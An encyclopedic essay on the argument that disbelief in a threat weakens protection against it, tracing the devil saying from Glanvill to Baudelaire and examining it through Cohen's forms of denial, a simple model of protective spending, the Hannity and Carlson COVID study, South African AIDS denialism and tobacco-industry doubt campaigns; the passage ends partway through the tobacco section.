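# The argument that disbelief in a threat weakens the effort to stop it, and its use in disinformation and cover-ups

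## The argument and its terms

People try to stop a harm when they think it could happen. If someone persuades them that it could not, they will probably try less hard, and if that person was mistaken or lying, they end up less protected than before. This reasoning easily leads to suspicion, because anyone who profits from a danger, or is the danger, has a reason to persuade others that it does not exist. Critics have made this argument about cigarette companies and about governments that hid disasters, and learned men in the seventeenth century made it about witches. Its best-known form is the saying that the devil's best trick is to persuade people that he does not exist.

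### The saying and its history

Most people now know the saying from *The Usual Suspects*, a 1995 crime film written by Christopher McQuarrie: "The greatest trick the Devil ever pulled was convincing the world he didn't exist." Verbal Kint, a small-time crook, says it about Keyser Söze, a crime lord whom others in the film take for a legend. Kint says the line twice, about an hour in and again near the end, according to the quotation collection WIST.

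The wording derives from Baudelaire's 1864 prose poem *Le joueur généreux* ("The Generous Gambler"), in which the narrator drinks with the devil and gambles away his soul. The devil tells him that nobody has a greater interest than himself in destroying superstition. He has feared for his power only once, he says, when he heard a preacher warn a congregation about people who boast of the progress of enlightenment. In the first translation given in WIST's *Le Spleen de Paris* (2023), the preacher told them that "the devil's cleverest trick is to persuade you that he does not exist".

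In Baudelaire, the line belongs to a preacher, and the devil repeats it to a man he has just fleeced. Writers who use the line seriously tend to omit both speakers. In *The Snare of the Devil*, a piece for a religious magazine, Parsons (2019) credits the thought directly to Baudelaire and adds that the devil has been quite successful at it. The omission unfortunately loses the devil's fear, which makes sense because a trick that works only on people who do not suspect it may fail once a preacher explains it.

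The idea predates Baudelaire. The Pastor's Workshop's *The greatest trick the Devil ever* (2018) traces it to *Quakerism Examined*, John Wilkinson's 1836 polemic against the Quaker Samuel Tuke. Wilkinson writes that one of "the artifices of Satan" is to make men believe that he does not exist. In *The greatest trick the Devil ever pulled*, O'Toole (2018) announced a history of the line to the American Dialect Society's mailing list and asked whether anyone knew of precursors before 1836.

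At least one version is 169 years older and gives much more of the reasoning. Joseph Glanvill addressed *Some philosophical considerations touching the being of witches and witchcraft* (1667) to Robert Hunt, who had recently been examining suspected witches. (An earlier version appeared in 1666, but most copies burned in the Great Fire of London, according to *Joseph Glanvill and Some Restoration Climates of Opinions*.) Glanvill reasoned that Providence does not let the devil harm people without their cooperation, so the devil has to trick them. Trickery depends on concealment, and therefore "his influence is never more dangerous than when his agency is least suspected". The devil's best strategy is thus to spread the belief that he is a product of fear and fancy. Glanvill added a step that the later versions leave out. People will not accept that there is no devil while they still believe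 the everyday evidence for him, so he must first get them to laugh at stories of witches and apparitions. Opinion was moving against Glanvill, and by around 1700 fewer and fewer educated people believed in the devil at all, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Who the Devil is the Devil?*

### The argument step by step

Nothing in this reasoning depends on the devil, and it is easier to examine without him. A *threat*, for the purposes of the argument, is a possible harm that someone could act to prevent or reduce, whether or not it is real. A *countermeasure* is anything people do to make a threat less likely or less harmful, from washing their hands to passing a law. *Threat denial* is the public claim that a threat does not exist, whether the speaker is sincere or not. With those words the argument goes:

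1. People guard against a threat in proportion to how real they think it is.
2. A claim that the threat is fictitious lowers that belief.
3. If the threat is real, less guarding means more harm.
4. So a party that gains from the threat has a motive to spread the claim that it is fictitious.

The argument has gaps, though it sounds close to common sense. People certainly don't always act against a threat in proportion to their belief in it. A family may fully believe in the danger of earthquakes and do nothing because reinforcing the house costs too much, and many drivers fasten their seat belts from habit without thinking of a crash. The argument needs only the weaker claim that people who believe less will do less, other things being equal. A denial also doesn't always lower belief. It may draw attention to a threat that nobody had heard of, or listeners may distrust the speaker so much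 that they conclude the opposite.

Less guarding leads to more harm only if the threat is real and the countermeasures work. People usually state only one of these conditions. If the villagers' only defence against a flood is a charm nailed to the door, a sceptic who talks them out of it does them no harm. If there is no threat, the sceptic spares them a *false alarm*, meaning effort spent on a threat that is not real or is much smaller than they believe.

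The argument's conclusion is only about a motive, and people often have motives for things they never do. Denial is also risky, since a party caught in a false one may not be believed about anything else. Some parties want their threats to be believed, such as a blackmailer, who gains nothing from a victim who thinks the threat is empty. The devil of the saying is among the dangers that do best against people who have relaxed. According to a passage reproduced in Mere Inkling's *God as the Author of Creation*, the first aim of devils, if there are any, is "to give you an anaesthetic", and people become aware of them only if that fails. Whether a given company, government or criminal group gains from disbelief, like the devil, or from belief, like the blackmailer, depends on the case.

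### Effect, strategy and proof

People who use the argument tend to switch between three claims. The *effect claim* is that disbelief in a threat reduces the effort to stop it. The *strategy claim* is that some party spreads disbelief to cause that reduction. The *proof claim* is that a denial, or a lack of visible harm, is evidence that the threat is real. Any one can be true while the other two are false.

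Suppose people in a town below a dam hear a rumour that the dam has cracked. A schoolteacher looks into it, honestly concludes that the rumour is false, and tells everyone, so people stop going to the evacuation drills. The effect claim is true in this case, but the strategy claim is false because the teacher only wanted to correct what looked like a mistake. The proof claim is also false, because the teacher could not see inside the concrete and would have said the same thing whatever its condition.

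In another version of the example, there is no teacher, and the dam's owner posts leaflets calling the cracks a myth, hoping the townspeople will stop pressing for inspections. The townspeople believe the leaflets, but the law requires an inspection every spring, so the inspectors still come and the dam gets as much attention as before. Here the strategy claim is true and the effect claim is false. The leaflets also aren't evidence of a crack, since the owner of a sound dam would be just as keen to avoid paying for inspections.

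Or suppose there are no leaflets, and a neighbour asks one of the dam's engineers about the rumour. The engineer, who only wants to get home, replies that nothing is wrong with the east gate, although nobody had mentioned the east gate. The neighbour misses the slip and leaves reassured, and the inspections continue as the law requires. Disbelief has not reduced anyone's effort, and the engineer was not trying to reduce it, but the denial is still some evidence that the dam has a problem.

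The effect claim requires evidence of what people do when their beliefs change. The strategy claim requires evidence of intentions, such as internal letters or insiders' testimony. The proof claim depends on whether this denial would have been any less likely if the threat were not real.

Glanvill made all three claims within two pages. The remark that the devil is most dangerous when least suspected is an effect claim, and the remark that it is in the devil's interest to be thought a phantom is a strategy claim. Glanvill also found it astonishing that clever people should be so confident, on such weak grounds, that there are no witches, and suggested that some kind of witchcraft must have affected their imaginations. The sceptics would then be "argument of what they deny". Glanvill hedged this with an "almost" and a "perhaps", but William Ramsey, a Presbyterian pastor in Philadelphia, did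 not hedge in *Spiritualism, a Satanic Delusion, and a Sign of the Times* (1856). Ramsey called the spread of disbelief "one of the most striking proofs of the personal existence of Satan". GRWelsh (2023) quotes the passage in *The greatest trick the Devil ever pulled*, on a philosophy forum, and comments that Christians often still argue this way.

Ramsey's proof is weak because people would also stop believing in the devil if there were no devil. Europe was taking up science and rationalism, which explains the disbelief without a deceiver. The devil is also an awkward example because he is both the threat and the party spreading the denial. The claim about his strategy can be true only if he exists, so anyone who uses it to prove his existence has assumed the conclusion. With a dam, by contrast, anybody can confirm that the owner exists, printed the leaflets and stood to save money without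 knowing whether the dam is cracked. One reply to GRWelsh's post reversed the saying and proposed that religion's greatest trick was to convince the world that the devil exists, a claim with the same form as the original and about as much evidence.

### Lies, cover-ups and honest mistakes

The sentence "the dam is sound" can be a lie, an honest mistake or the truth, depending on the state of the dam, what the speaker knows and what the speaker is trying to do. *Disinformation* consists of false or misleading claims spread by people who mean to mislead. The definition includes misleading claims because a speaker can deceive with statements that are literally true. In a *cover-up*, people who know about or suspect a harm hide or destroy evidence of it, and usually also give a false explanation of the harm. In a *sincere error*, the speaker believes a false claim and wants the listeners to have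 the truth.

The same claim can be disinformation from one person and a sincere error from another. If the owner knows about a crack, the leaflet is disinformation, but a shopkeeper who believes it and repeats it to customers is only mistaken. Showing that a denial began as a lie therefore does not show that the people now repeating it are lying. A selfish motive does not make a denial a lie either. If the dam is sound, an owner who says so purely to save money is still telling the truth.

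The sociologist Stanley Cohen, who studied how people and governments respond to reports of atrocities, gives the most thorough account of denial. *States of Denial* (Cohen, 2001) says that a person who asserts that something did not happen may be right and speaking in good faith, may be deliberately lying, or may be in a state between the two, where people "know and don't know at the same time". One example is the villagers who lived around the Mauthausen concentration camp in Austria. Forty years later, many of them told the historian Gordon Horwitz that they had seen the smoke and heard the rumours but had not really known what was going on. They had not asked many questions. Organisations can create the same condition on purpose, since it is often convenient for a manager not to learn exactly what subordinates are doing. A manager who has taken care never to see the inspection reports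 can truthfully say "I knew of no problem", so a test based on what the speaker knows is less clear-cut than it seems.

Cohen thought that political denial is mostly calculated and easy to see through, so official denials do not usually call for such subtlety. In his view, most people assume that a government denying an atrocity is lying unless there is evidence to the contrary. That may be a sensible assumption about atrocities, but it is a small everyday version of the proof claim, and it is wrong whenever the accusation is false.

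Cohen points out that calling someone's "I didn't know" a denial, in the strict sense, assumes that the person did know. In ordinary speech, too, calling people deniers implies that what they deny is true. Threat denial, as defined above, doesn't imply this, so a person who correctly says that a threat does not exist has still engaged in it. If the term implied that the threat was real, using it would settle that question by definition.

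### What a denial denies

Cohen also distinguishes three forms of denial by their content. *Literal denial* is the assertion that something did not happen or is not true, for example that there was no massacre or that the witnesses are all lying. In *interpretive denial*, the speaker admits that something happened but gives it another meaning, for example by calling a forced expulsion a "transfer of populations". In *implicatory denial*, a term Cohen calls clumsy, the person does not dispute the facts or their usual meaning but rejects what would normally follow from them. An example is a passenger who watches a mugging on the underground and understands what is happening, but thinks "someone else will deal with it".

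Cohen had met all of these first-hand. In 1990 he began work with Daphna Golan of the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem on allegations that interrogators were torturing Palestinian detainees. Official and mainstream critics replied that it did not happen, and that the organisation was biased or gullible. They also said that what did happen was not torture, and was morally justified anyway. These answers are not very consistent, though a government can use each with a different audience. Cohen seems to have been more troubled by what followed. Newspapers widely reproduced drawings of the methods and people openly discussed a taboo subject, but the silence soon returned. Hardly anyone still doubted the facts, yet there was no outrage. This limits the argument, because belief in a harm may be necessary for action against it but far from sufficient.

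Of the three forms, the argument is mainly about literal denial. Its first premise concerns how real a threat seems to people, and literal denial acts directly on that belief. Literal denial also removes the reason for every countermeasure, because someone who thinks there is no crack has no reason to do anything about it. Someone who hears that the crack is only "surface weathering" may still want an engineer to look at it, and someone who thinks it is the county's problem at least knows it exists. The devil of the saying likewise convinces people that he does not exist, rather than that he is harmless or a matter for the clergy.

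Cohen's scheme does not fit threats perfectly, because the atrocities Cohen studied had already taken place, while a threat is a harm that may still lie ahead. Investigators can check "there was no massacre" against graves and records, but "the dam will not fail" is a judgement of probability, and two competent engineers with the same measurements can honestly disagree about it. People who deny threats are therefore probably sincere more often than officials who deny massacres. The forms of denial are also harder to tell apart. "There is a risk, but it is far too small to bother with" is interpretive denial by Cohen's scheme, since it admits that a risk exists, but a town that believes it will cancel its drills just as it would if it believed there was no risk.

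## How belief in a danger affects the effort against it

People stop guarding against a risk once it seems small enough, and how small depends on what they could lose and how well their precautions work. Simple algebra can express this relation fairly exactly.

### A model of spending on protection

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), Ehrlich and Becker distinguished two ways of spending money against a loss: self-insurance, which makes the loss smaller, and self-protection, which makes it less likely. An evacuation drill is self-insurance because it saves lives if a dam fails, while repairing the dam is self-protection. Economists' full models of these choices include attitudes to risk, but a simpler model without them is enough to examine the argument.

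Suppose a farmer has a barn worth *L* and believes that it will burn down this year with probability *p*. The farmer can spend an amount *e* on clearing brush and renewing old wiring. Each pound removes the same share of whatever risk is left, so the probability falls to *p* · exp(−*k* · *e*), where *k* measures how well the money works. The expected cost of the year, meaning the average over many years like it, is the expected loss that remains plus the money spent:

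*p* · *L* · exp(−*k* · *e*) + *e*

One more pound reduces the expected loss by about *k* · *p* · *L* · exp(−*k* · *e*), and it is worth spending as long as that saving is more than a pound. The farmer should stop when the saving is exactly a pound, which happens at

*e* = ln(*k* · *p* · *L*) / *k*

This holds if *k* · *p* · *L* is greater than 1. Otherwise, even the first pound spent saves no more than a pound, so the best *e* is zero.

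If a barn is worth 1,000 pounds and *k* is 0.1, each pound spent removes just under a tenth of the remaining risk. A farmer who puts the chance of fire at 50% spends 39.1 pounds, and one who puts it at 10% spends 23.0. One who puts it at 1% spends nothing, because with these numbers another pound pays for itself only while the risk is above 1%.

Now let the true chance of fire be 50%, whatever the farmer believes:

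| Believed chance of fire | Spending (pounds) | True chance after spending | True expected cost (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39.1 | 1% | 49.1 |
| 25% | 32.2 | 2% | 52.2 |
| 10% | 23.0 | 5% | 73.0 |
| 5% | 16.1 | 10% | 116.1 |
| 2% | 6.9 | 25% | 256.9 |
| 1% | 0 | 50% | 500.0 |

The argument's first premise was that people guard against a threat in proportion to how real they think it is. In the model they don't, because spending follows the logarithm of belief, and each halving of belief takes the same 6.9 pounds off the spending until there is almost nothing left to take. At first this hardly matters. A farmer who believes 25% when the truth is 50% is only about 3 pounds worse off than a well-informed neighbour. Nearly all the damage comes at the bottom of the table, where a farmer who believes 1% faces an expected cost of 500 pounds instead of about 49. (If barns never burn, of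 course, that farmer is right and the others are wasting their money.)

Doubt alone can end the effort to prevent a danger. Someone who wants barns left unprotected only has to persuade farmers that fire is too unlikely to be worth guarding against, not that it is impossible. But a denial that leaves people somewhat less worried than they should be may do very little harm, and people who use the argument rarely allow for this.

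Disbelief in the precautions can have the same result as disbelief in the fire. If *k* is 0.01 instead of 0.1, a farmer stops spending when the believed risk falls to 10%, rather than 1%. If *k* is 0.002, even a farmer who believes the risk is 50% spends nothing. But at a *k* of 0.01, that farmer spends 160.9 pounds, about four times as much as at a *k* of 0.1, because weaker precautions take more money to reduce the risk by the same amount. People who hear that a precaution works badly may therefore do more of it, until they think it so weak that they give up on it.

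The model leaves out the many precautions that are all or nothing, such as vaccination, where effort drops from full to none at a single level of belief. It also assumes that the farmer bears the whole loss and makes the whole decision, which is not true of an infectious disease or a government programme. Economists have shown that a person who dislikes risk more may rationally spend less on self-protection, because the money is gone even if the barn burns, which makes the worst outcome slightly worse.

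### Experiments that raise people's sense of risk

Few people use logarithms to choose their precautions, so experiments are needed to test whether real people behave at all like the farmer. Surveys that compare worried people with unworried ones are a poor guide, because protection also affects worry. Someone who has just had a flu jab may rate the risk of flu as low because of the jab, and it will then look as if people who think the risk is low are the ones who protect themselves. Experimenters avoid this by raising the sense of risk in a randomly chosen group and comparing what that group does with what the other participants do.

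Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, pooled the results of experiments that raised people's sense of risk. They measured the effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. Raising people's sense of risk changed their intentions by a *d* of 0.31, across 217 comparisons, and their behaviour by 0.23, across 93. If behaviour follows a bell curve in both groups, a *d* of 0.23 means that the average person in the more worried group did more than about 59% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

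Sheeran and colleagues describe this effect as real but small. It was larger when experimenters also persuaded people that the recommended action would work and that they were capable of taking it, reaching 0.98 for intentions and 0.45 for behaviour (about 67% by the same calculation). Making the action less burdensome or the harm seem more severe also helped. This roughly fits the farmer's sums, in which the believed probability matters only in combination with the size of the loss and the usefulness of the precaution.

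Sheeran and colleagues included only experiments that had succeeded in raising people's sense of risk, because they wanted to know what happens once belief has changed. The argument about denial has two steps, from a message to a belief and from the belief to an action, and their figures cover only the second.

Warning people about a danger can do surprisingly little to make them believe in it. Parsons, Newby and French (2018), in *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, reviewed randomised trials of messages about the risks of vaccine-preventable diseases, including trials in which the message had failed. They found 18 trials and could pool 16. The messages raised people's sense of risk by a *d* of only 0.16, and their effects on the intention to get vaccinated (0.14) and on actual vaccination (0.04) were too small to tell apart from chance. In vaccination experiments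 where belief did change, Sheeran and colleagues had found effects of 0.38 on intention and 0.33 on behaviour. The most likely explanation for the gap is that most of the messages in the 2018 review barely changed what people believed.

Warnings about disease may still be useful. Parsons and colleagues report a shortage of good trials, and few of those they found included messages meant to persuade people that the vaccine worked or that they could manage to get it. In 14 of the 18, researchers also asked people how likely they thought they were to catch the disease, when it would have been better to ask how likely they would be to catch it without the vaccine. The first question muddles cause and effect, because a person whom the message has persuaded to get vaccinated can truthfully give a low answer.

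### Experiments with messages that deny a danger

Almost all of this research concerns warnings, while the argument concerns denials, which may not simply have the opposite effect. There is some evidence that denials are more powerful. *Gender and ideological orientation moderate the influence of climate misinformation* (Larzabal‐Fernandez, Castrechini Trotta and Vázquez, 2025) cites a pooled analysis by Rode and colleagues in which attempts to make people more sceptical about climate change shifted attitudes considerably more than attempts to make them less sceptical. But researchers have mostly measured whether denials change what people think, rather than what they do.

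Larzabal‐Fernandez and colleagues ran two experiments on people's intentions to act on climate change, with 673 participants in Spain and 365 in Ecuador. They told some participants that scientists do not agree that humans are changing the climate, and others that scientists do agree. In Ecuador, a third group received no information on this. The researchers then asked participants how willing they were to take steps such as living without a car, eating organic food or buying fewer clothes. In both countries, right-wing men who were told that scientists do not agree intended to do less than right-wing men who were told that they do. The messages had no consistent effect on women or left-wing men.

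This supports the effect claim for one group, probably the one most ready to accept the denial. The support is weaker than it looks, because the difference in the Spanish experiment could come from the confirming message as much as from the denying one, and because people can state an intention without acting on it. The results for warnings suggest the same caution about the second step. In a 27-country study by Većkalov and colleagues, described by Larzabal‐Fernandez and colleagues, news of the scientific consensus corrected people's beliefs and worried them slightly more but did not change their support for public action. Perhaps people see little connection between climate change and anything they personally could do about it, in which case the problem is *k*.

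Some social media influencers recommend eating raw chicken, claiming it helps with back pain, dizziness and acne, although about one packet of chicken in 25 in American shops carries salmonella. In *Information Source–Message Effect on Consumers' Intentions to Adhere to Food Safety Practices*, Benitez, Wingenbach and colleagues (2026) showed 727 American adults an expert's video about eating raw chicken, an influencer's misleading one, or a control video. People who watched the expert thought raw chicken more dangerous, and people who thought it more dangerous tended to have stronger intentions to cook it properly. After accounting for perceived danger, however, both the expert's and the influencer's viewers had weaker intentions than people who watched the control video. These results are hard to interpret because the participants' own preferences determined which video they saw, so the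 three groups may have differed in their kitchen habits from the start.

### Two television programmes and the coronavirus

The most persuasive evidence that playing down a danger leads to deaths comes from outside the laboratory. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020) compared the two most popular cable news programmes in the United States, *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, which Fox News broadcast one after the other every evening to about four million viewers each. Both were conservative and supported President Trump, and they were fairly similar until early 2020, when their hosts disagreed about the coronavirus. Tucker Carlson was calling it a possible pandemic by 28 January, and on 25 February he told viewers that it could kill more than a million Americans. Sean Hannity hardly mentioned it for most of February. On 27 February he pointed out that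 it had killed nobody in the country, whereas flu had killed 61,000 people in 2017, and on 2 March he accused Democrats of using fear of the virus as a political weapon. By the middle of March both hosts were treating it as serious.

The researchers supplemented their own impression of the programmes by paying five people to read the script of each episode that mentioned the virus and say whether it indicated that many Americans would fall seriously ill or die. For almost the whole period, the readers rated Carlson's programme the most alarming of Fox's evening programmes and Hannity's the least.

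On 3 April they surveyed Republicans aged 55 or older, including 1,045 who watched Fox News at least once a week. They asked these viewers whether and when they had changed their behaviour because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more or cancelling a trip. Hannity's viewers had changed about four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier. By 1 March, Hannity's viewers were 11.2 percentage points less likely than other Fox viewers to have changed anything, and Carlson's 11.7 points more likely.

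However, people choose what they watch. Those who did not want to hear about a virus may have preferred Hannity, and they may also have misremembered dates. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore turned to records of cases and deaths in each county. These do not depend on viewers' memories, but viewers' choice of programme could still distort the results. To address this, they used the television schedule, which affected whether people watched Hannity but did not reflect their opinions or caution.

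In areas where many people have the television on when *Hannity* starts and Fox News is popular, more people will end up watching *Hannity* just because it is on. The researchers multiplied the share of televisions switched on at that hour by Fox's share of the local audience, and used the product to predict how much people watched *Hannity* compared with *Tucker Carlson Tonight*. They left *Hannity*'s own audience out of the first share and both programmes' audiences out of the second, so that the hosts' local popularity could not affect the prediction. They also controlled for each share separately. Economists call such a predictor an *instrumental variable*. It gives the right answer only if it is connected with the spread of the virus solely through which programme people watched, and nobody can prove that. But the product was unrelated to many local characteristics that might have mattered,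 and the results held up when the researchers predicted viewing from the time of sunset instead.

Areas where viewership of *Hannity* relative to *Tucker Carlson Tonight* was one standard deviation higher had about 34% more cases on 14 March and about 24% more deaths on 28 March. The timing fits the explanation. The programmes' coverage diverged first, their viewers' precautions diverged about two weeks later, and cases and deaths diverged after that. The gap in cases also began to shrink in mid-March, after the coverage had converged.

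Early in an epidemic, a few days' delay in washing hands could lead to 34% more cases, even though only a minority of people watched either programme. If cases double every three days, an area with 34% more cases is less than a day and a half ahead of its neighbour. Viewers who caught the virus also passed it on to people who had never watched Fox News. In the researchers' epidemic model, delays like those in the survey could produce effects of about this size. The example of the farmer with the barn fits this case poorly, because much of the harm from one person's disbelief fell on others.

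It is less clear how much of the effect came from playing the danger down. The instrument measures viewership of one programme relative to the other, so the result combines the harm of Hannity's dismissals with the benefit of Carlson's warnings. For most of February, Hannity was closer to ignoring the danger than denying it. The survey does suggest that both hosts had an effect, because it compares each host's viewers with other Fox viewers, but it is also the evidence most open to self-selection.

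Bursztyn and colleagues state that they are not accusing anyone of deliberately misrepresenting the facts, and that the hosts' statements may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time. For much of February, even Anthony Fauci, head of the government's infectious disease institute, suggested that the virus was unlikely to be a serious threat to the country. Viewers who started washing their hands too late were at the same risk whether or not the hosts were sincere. The study therefore supports the effect claim but has no bearing on the strategy claim.

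### AIDS denial in the South African government

In South Africa, the disbelief that mattered most was the president's. By 2000, one pregnant woman in five was HIV-positive and AIDS was the country's leading cause of death, according to *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance*. Around this time Thabo Mbeki, who became president in 1999, came across a newspaper article by a magistrate with no medical training who had drawn on the writings of American AIDS denialists. Mbeki came to doubt that HIV causes AIDS. In 2000 he convened a panel to discuss the cause of the disease and acknowledged that he was unconvinced. *HIV Denial in the Internet Era* (Smith and Novella, 2007) reports that some of his ideas came from material he had found online. Later that year Mbeki agreed to withdraw from the debate, but he afterwards suggested reviewing the health budget with less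 emphasis on AIDS.

*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) describes how the government limited access to AIDS drugs in the meantime. In 1999 Mbeki announced that it would not provide zidovudine, which treats AIDS and helps to stop mothers from infecting their babies. He said the drug was toxic. The government restricted the use of nevirapine, which also protects babies, although the manufacturer was offering it free for five years. It also obstructed a $72 million grant from the Global Fund, an international funder of health programmes, to the province of KwaZulu-Natal. The health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, recommended garlic, lemon juice and beetroot.

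Mbeki also disputed that many South Africans were dying of AIDS, according to Daily Maverick. In the farmer's terms, the government doubted both the probability of the harm and the usefulness of the precautions, so it unsurprisingly spent little. The doubts about the drugs followed from the doubts about the virus, because the drugs work by attacking HIV, and if the virus were harmless, there would be no point in attacking it with something toxic.

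To estimate the loss of life, Chigwedere and colleagues compared the treatment that people received from 2000 to 2005 with the treatment they thought the country could have provided. They assumed that a willing government could have treated 5% of patients in 2000 and gradually more as drug prices fell and foreign money arrived, reaching 50% in 2005. For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between possible and actual treatment. In 2005, for example, about 320,000 people died of AIDS, and 23% of patients were receiving the drugs instead of 50%, so the 27-point gap represents 86,400 people. The total for the six years is 334,300 people. Counting 6.7 extra years of life for each person gives a loss of about 2.2 million years.

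Chigwedere and colleagues made a similar calculation for babies. Mothers were infecting about 60,000 babies a year, and nevirapine had reduced such infections by 47% in a trial. If the drug had reached 55% of mothers by 2005, instead of somewhat under 30%, about 35,500 babies would have escaped infection over the six years. In all, the researchers estimated that at least 3.8 million years of life were lost.

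The calculation depends heavily on how many people the country could have treated. If the most it could have reached by 2005 was 40%, instead of the assumed 50%, the number of early deaths falls to 226,800. At 70%, it rises to 503,300. Fifty per cent looks modest beside neighbouring Botswana (85%) and Namibia (71%), but a larger country may have had more trouble training staff and supplying clinics. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* notes that treatment stayed far behind plan even after the government had adopted one. That could mean that a willing government would also have been slow, or that the government was still unwilling.

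Comparing provinces within South Africa avoids part of this difficulty. The Western Cape defied national policy and used the drugs more widely. The political economist Nicoli Nattrass estimated that if the national government had matched that province, it could have prevented 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007, as summarised in AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*. This estimate and the other one cover different periods, so they agree less closely than they appear to, but the two methods share few assumptions. The Western Cape is also one of the richer provinces, so the others might not have been able to match it.

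A more radical objection came from Peter Duesberg, an American biologist who denies that HIV causes AIDS. He and his colleagues argued that there could have been no great epidemic, because South Africa's population had grown by 20 million in three decades and official statistics recorded few AIDS deaths. AIDSTruth's *What do we know about AIDS deaths in South Africa?* (2012) answers the first point by noting that South Africans had between 1 and 1.2 million babies a year, so the population could keep growing while annual deaths rose from about 400,000 in 1997 to about 650,000 in 2006. That rise also undermines the second point, because it counts deaths from all causes and so does not depend on what doctors wrote on the certificates. The objection is weak, and the main uncertainty is about what a different government would have achieved.

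Some of the shortfall may have come from cost rather than disbelief, and Chigwedere and colleagues accept that cost can be a legitimate reason for delay. But a government that is only short of money does not usually restrict a free drug or obstruct a grant, so those two decisions are the best evidence that belief made the difference. The available accounts also suggest that Mbeki was sincere. As with the television hosts, the harm did not depend on an intention to deceive. It also did not depend on persuading patients, because the people who controlled the supply did not believe in the drugs, even though many South Africans wanted and campaigned for them.

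### When belief and effort come apart

Belief in a danger has the least effect on effort when people are fatalistic. A farmer who is certain that the barn will burn still spends nothing if *k* is 0.001 or less, because no affordable precaution makes enough difference. The extended parallel process model, a psychological theory of fear in persuasion that Benitez and colleagues use, includes a similar idea. In this model, people who think a danger is serious take precautions if they think they can do something about it. If they think they can't, they try to get rid of the fear instead, often by rejecting the warning.

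This complicates the argument, because here disbelief results from inaction, and correcting it may achieve little unless people also learn what they can do. It also means that a party that gains from a threat can claim that nothing can be done instead of denying the threat. That claim may work just as well and is sometimes easier to defend.

Habit keeps people taking precautions even after their beliefs change. Most people wash their hands after using the toilet without thinking of any particular disease. Denying a danger therefore does little to weaken a habitual precaution, though it may keep people from forming the habit in the first place. Warnings can also fail when behaviour is automatic. In a field study from January 2026, *'Cough and sneeze into your elbow'*, people who more frequently saw public health messages thought COVID-19 and flu were riskier, but they were no more likely to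 cough into their elbows or stay at home when ill, or even to intend to. One possible reason is that people cough before they have time to think about it.

Legal requirements work similarly, as with the dam inspections that continued whatever the townspeople believed. In *Public protection against misperceived risks*, Pauly, Kunreuther and Vaupel (1984) discuss compulsory protection for people who underestimate dangers such as floods, and observe that politicians often ignore such proposals or prefer to compensate victims afterwards. Voters who don't expect a flood are unlikely to support politicians who make them pay to prevent it. A law therefore protects people from their own disbelief as long as enough others believe in the danger to keep the law and enforce it.

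South Africa shows how much can depend on enforcement. In 2002 the Treatment Action Campaign, a movement of patients and activists, won a Constitutional Court case that obliged the government to make nevirapine available. According to the figures Chigwedere and colleagues use, the drug programme still reached only about 5% of the mothers who needed it in 2003 and 10% in 2004. Lack of capacity may explain part of the low coverage, but officials who think a drug is poisonous are also unlikely to distribute it quickly.

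People also take precautions for reasons other than their own danger. Many who thought that COVID-19 would do them no harm wore masks to protect a grandparent, or because everyone else in the shop was wearing one. *Motivational effectiveness of prosocial public health messaging to reduce respiratory infection risk*, a review from December 2025, covers randomised trials of messages that asked people to protect others. The messages helped in twenty-six trials, showed no difference in nine and did harm in one, although most of the trials measured intentions. A message that tells healthy young people they are in no danger may therefore have less effect than its author hopes if they still believe their grandparents are at risk.

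Such motives can also weaken for reasons unrelated to disbelief. *Economic shock and the erosion of COVID-19 precautionary behavior in Canada* (February 2026) reports an experiment from early in the pandemic in which bad economic news made Canadians expect both themselves and others to follow health advice less. The news could have this effect without containing any information about the virus. Similarly, if a town below a dam stops holding evacuation drills, someone may have persuaded residents that the dam is safe, but residents may also have run short of money or noticed that their neighbours no longer attend.

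## Industries that disputed the harm done by their products

Sean Hannity and Thabo Mbeki may well have believed what they said, but some of the best evidence that people spread disbelief on purpose comes from companies whose products harmed people. *Manufactured doubt* is a paid or organised effort to make a well-supported finding look unsettled.

Outsiders rarely see such an effort from the inside, but they have seen the cigarette industry's. In 1994 an anonymous whistleblower leaked a few thousand confidential pages from the Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation. Some of them reached a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who gave them to the university's library. According to UCSF, the company sued to have them removed and lost. Later lawsuits forced the cigarette companies to release far more pages.

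### What the cigarette companies knew

Lung cancer was once so rare that doctors had published only about 140 cases by 1900. The historian Robert Proctor, in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* (2012), describes how the evidence against cigarettes grew as the disease became more common. In 1950, researchers published five studies of who gets lung cancer, including one that compared British patients with people who did not have the disease. In 1953, Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their shaved backs. *Life* magazine covered the experiment over several pages, and tobacco companies' share prices fell sharply.

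People inside the companies had been following the same research. In 1946 the research director of Lorillard wrote privately that there was just enough evidence to justify presuming that tobacco might contribute to cancer. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for upper management and concluded that the studies of patients were confirming the link. That summer the American Tobacco Company paid for secret animal tests, which found that the tobacco was to blame rather than the paper. In December, one company's research director said in a confidential interview that it would be wonderful to be first with a "cancer-free cigarette". Another thought it fortunate for the companies that smokers could not break the habit.

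These remarks express different degrees of belief. The Lorillard note of 1946 describes a suspicion, and an executive who read only Teague's survey could still have hoped that the link would turn out to be a mistake. That hope was harder to hold by 1958, when three scientists from British American Tobacco toured the United States and consulted dozens of experts inside and outside the industry, all but one of whom thought the link had been proved. Four years later Alan Rodgman of Reynolds called the evidence for it "overwhelming" and the evidence against it "scant". The companies' private beliefs changed a good deal between 1946 and 1962, while their public position stayed the same. Proctor, who has testified against the industry in court, reports that the companies refused to admit any harm until the end of the century.

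### The Frank Statement and the research committee

On 14 December 1953 the heads of almost all the major American cigarette manufacturers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The next day they met John Hill, whose public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, became their adviser. Hill told them to call for more research rather than deny the findings of harm, according to TobaccoTactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*.

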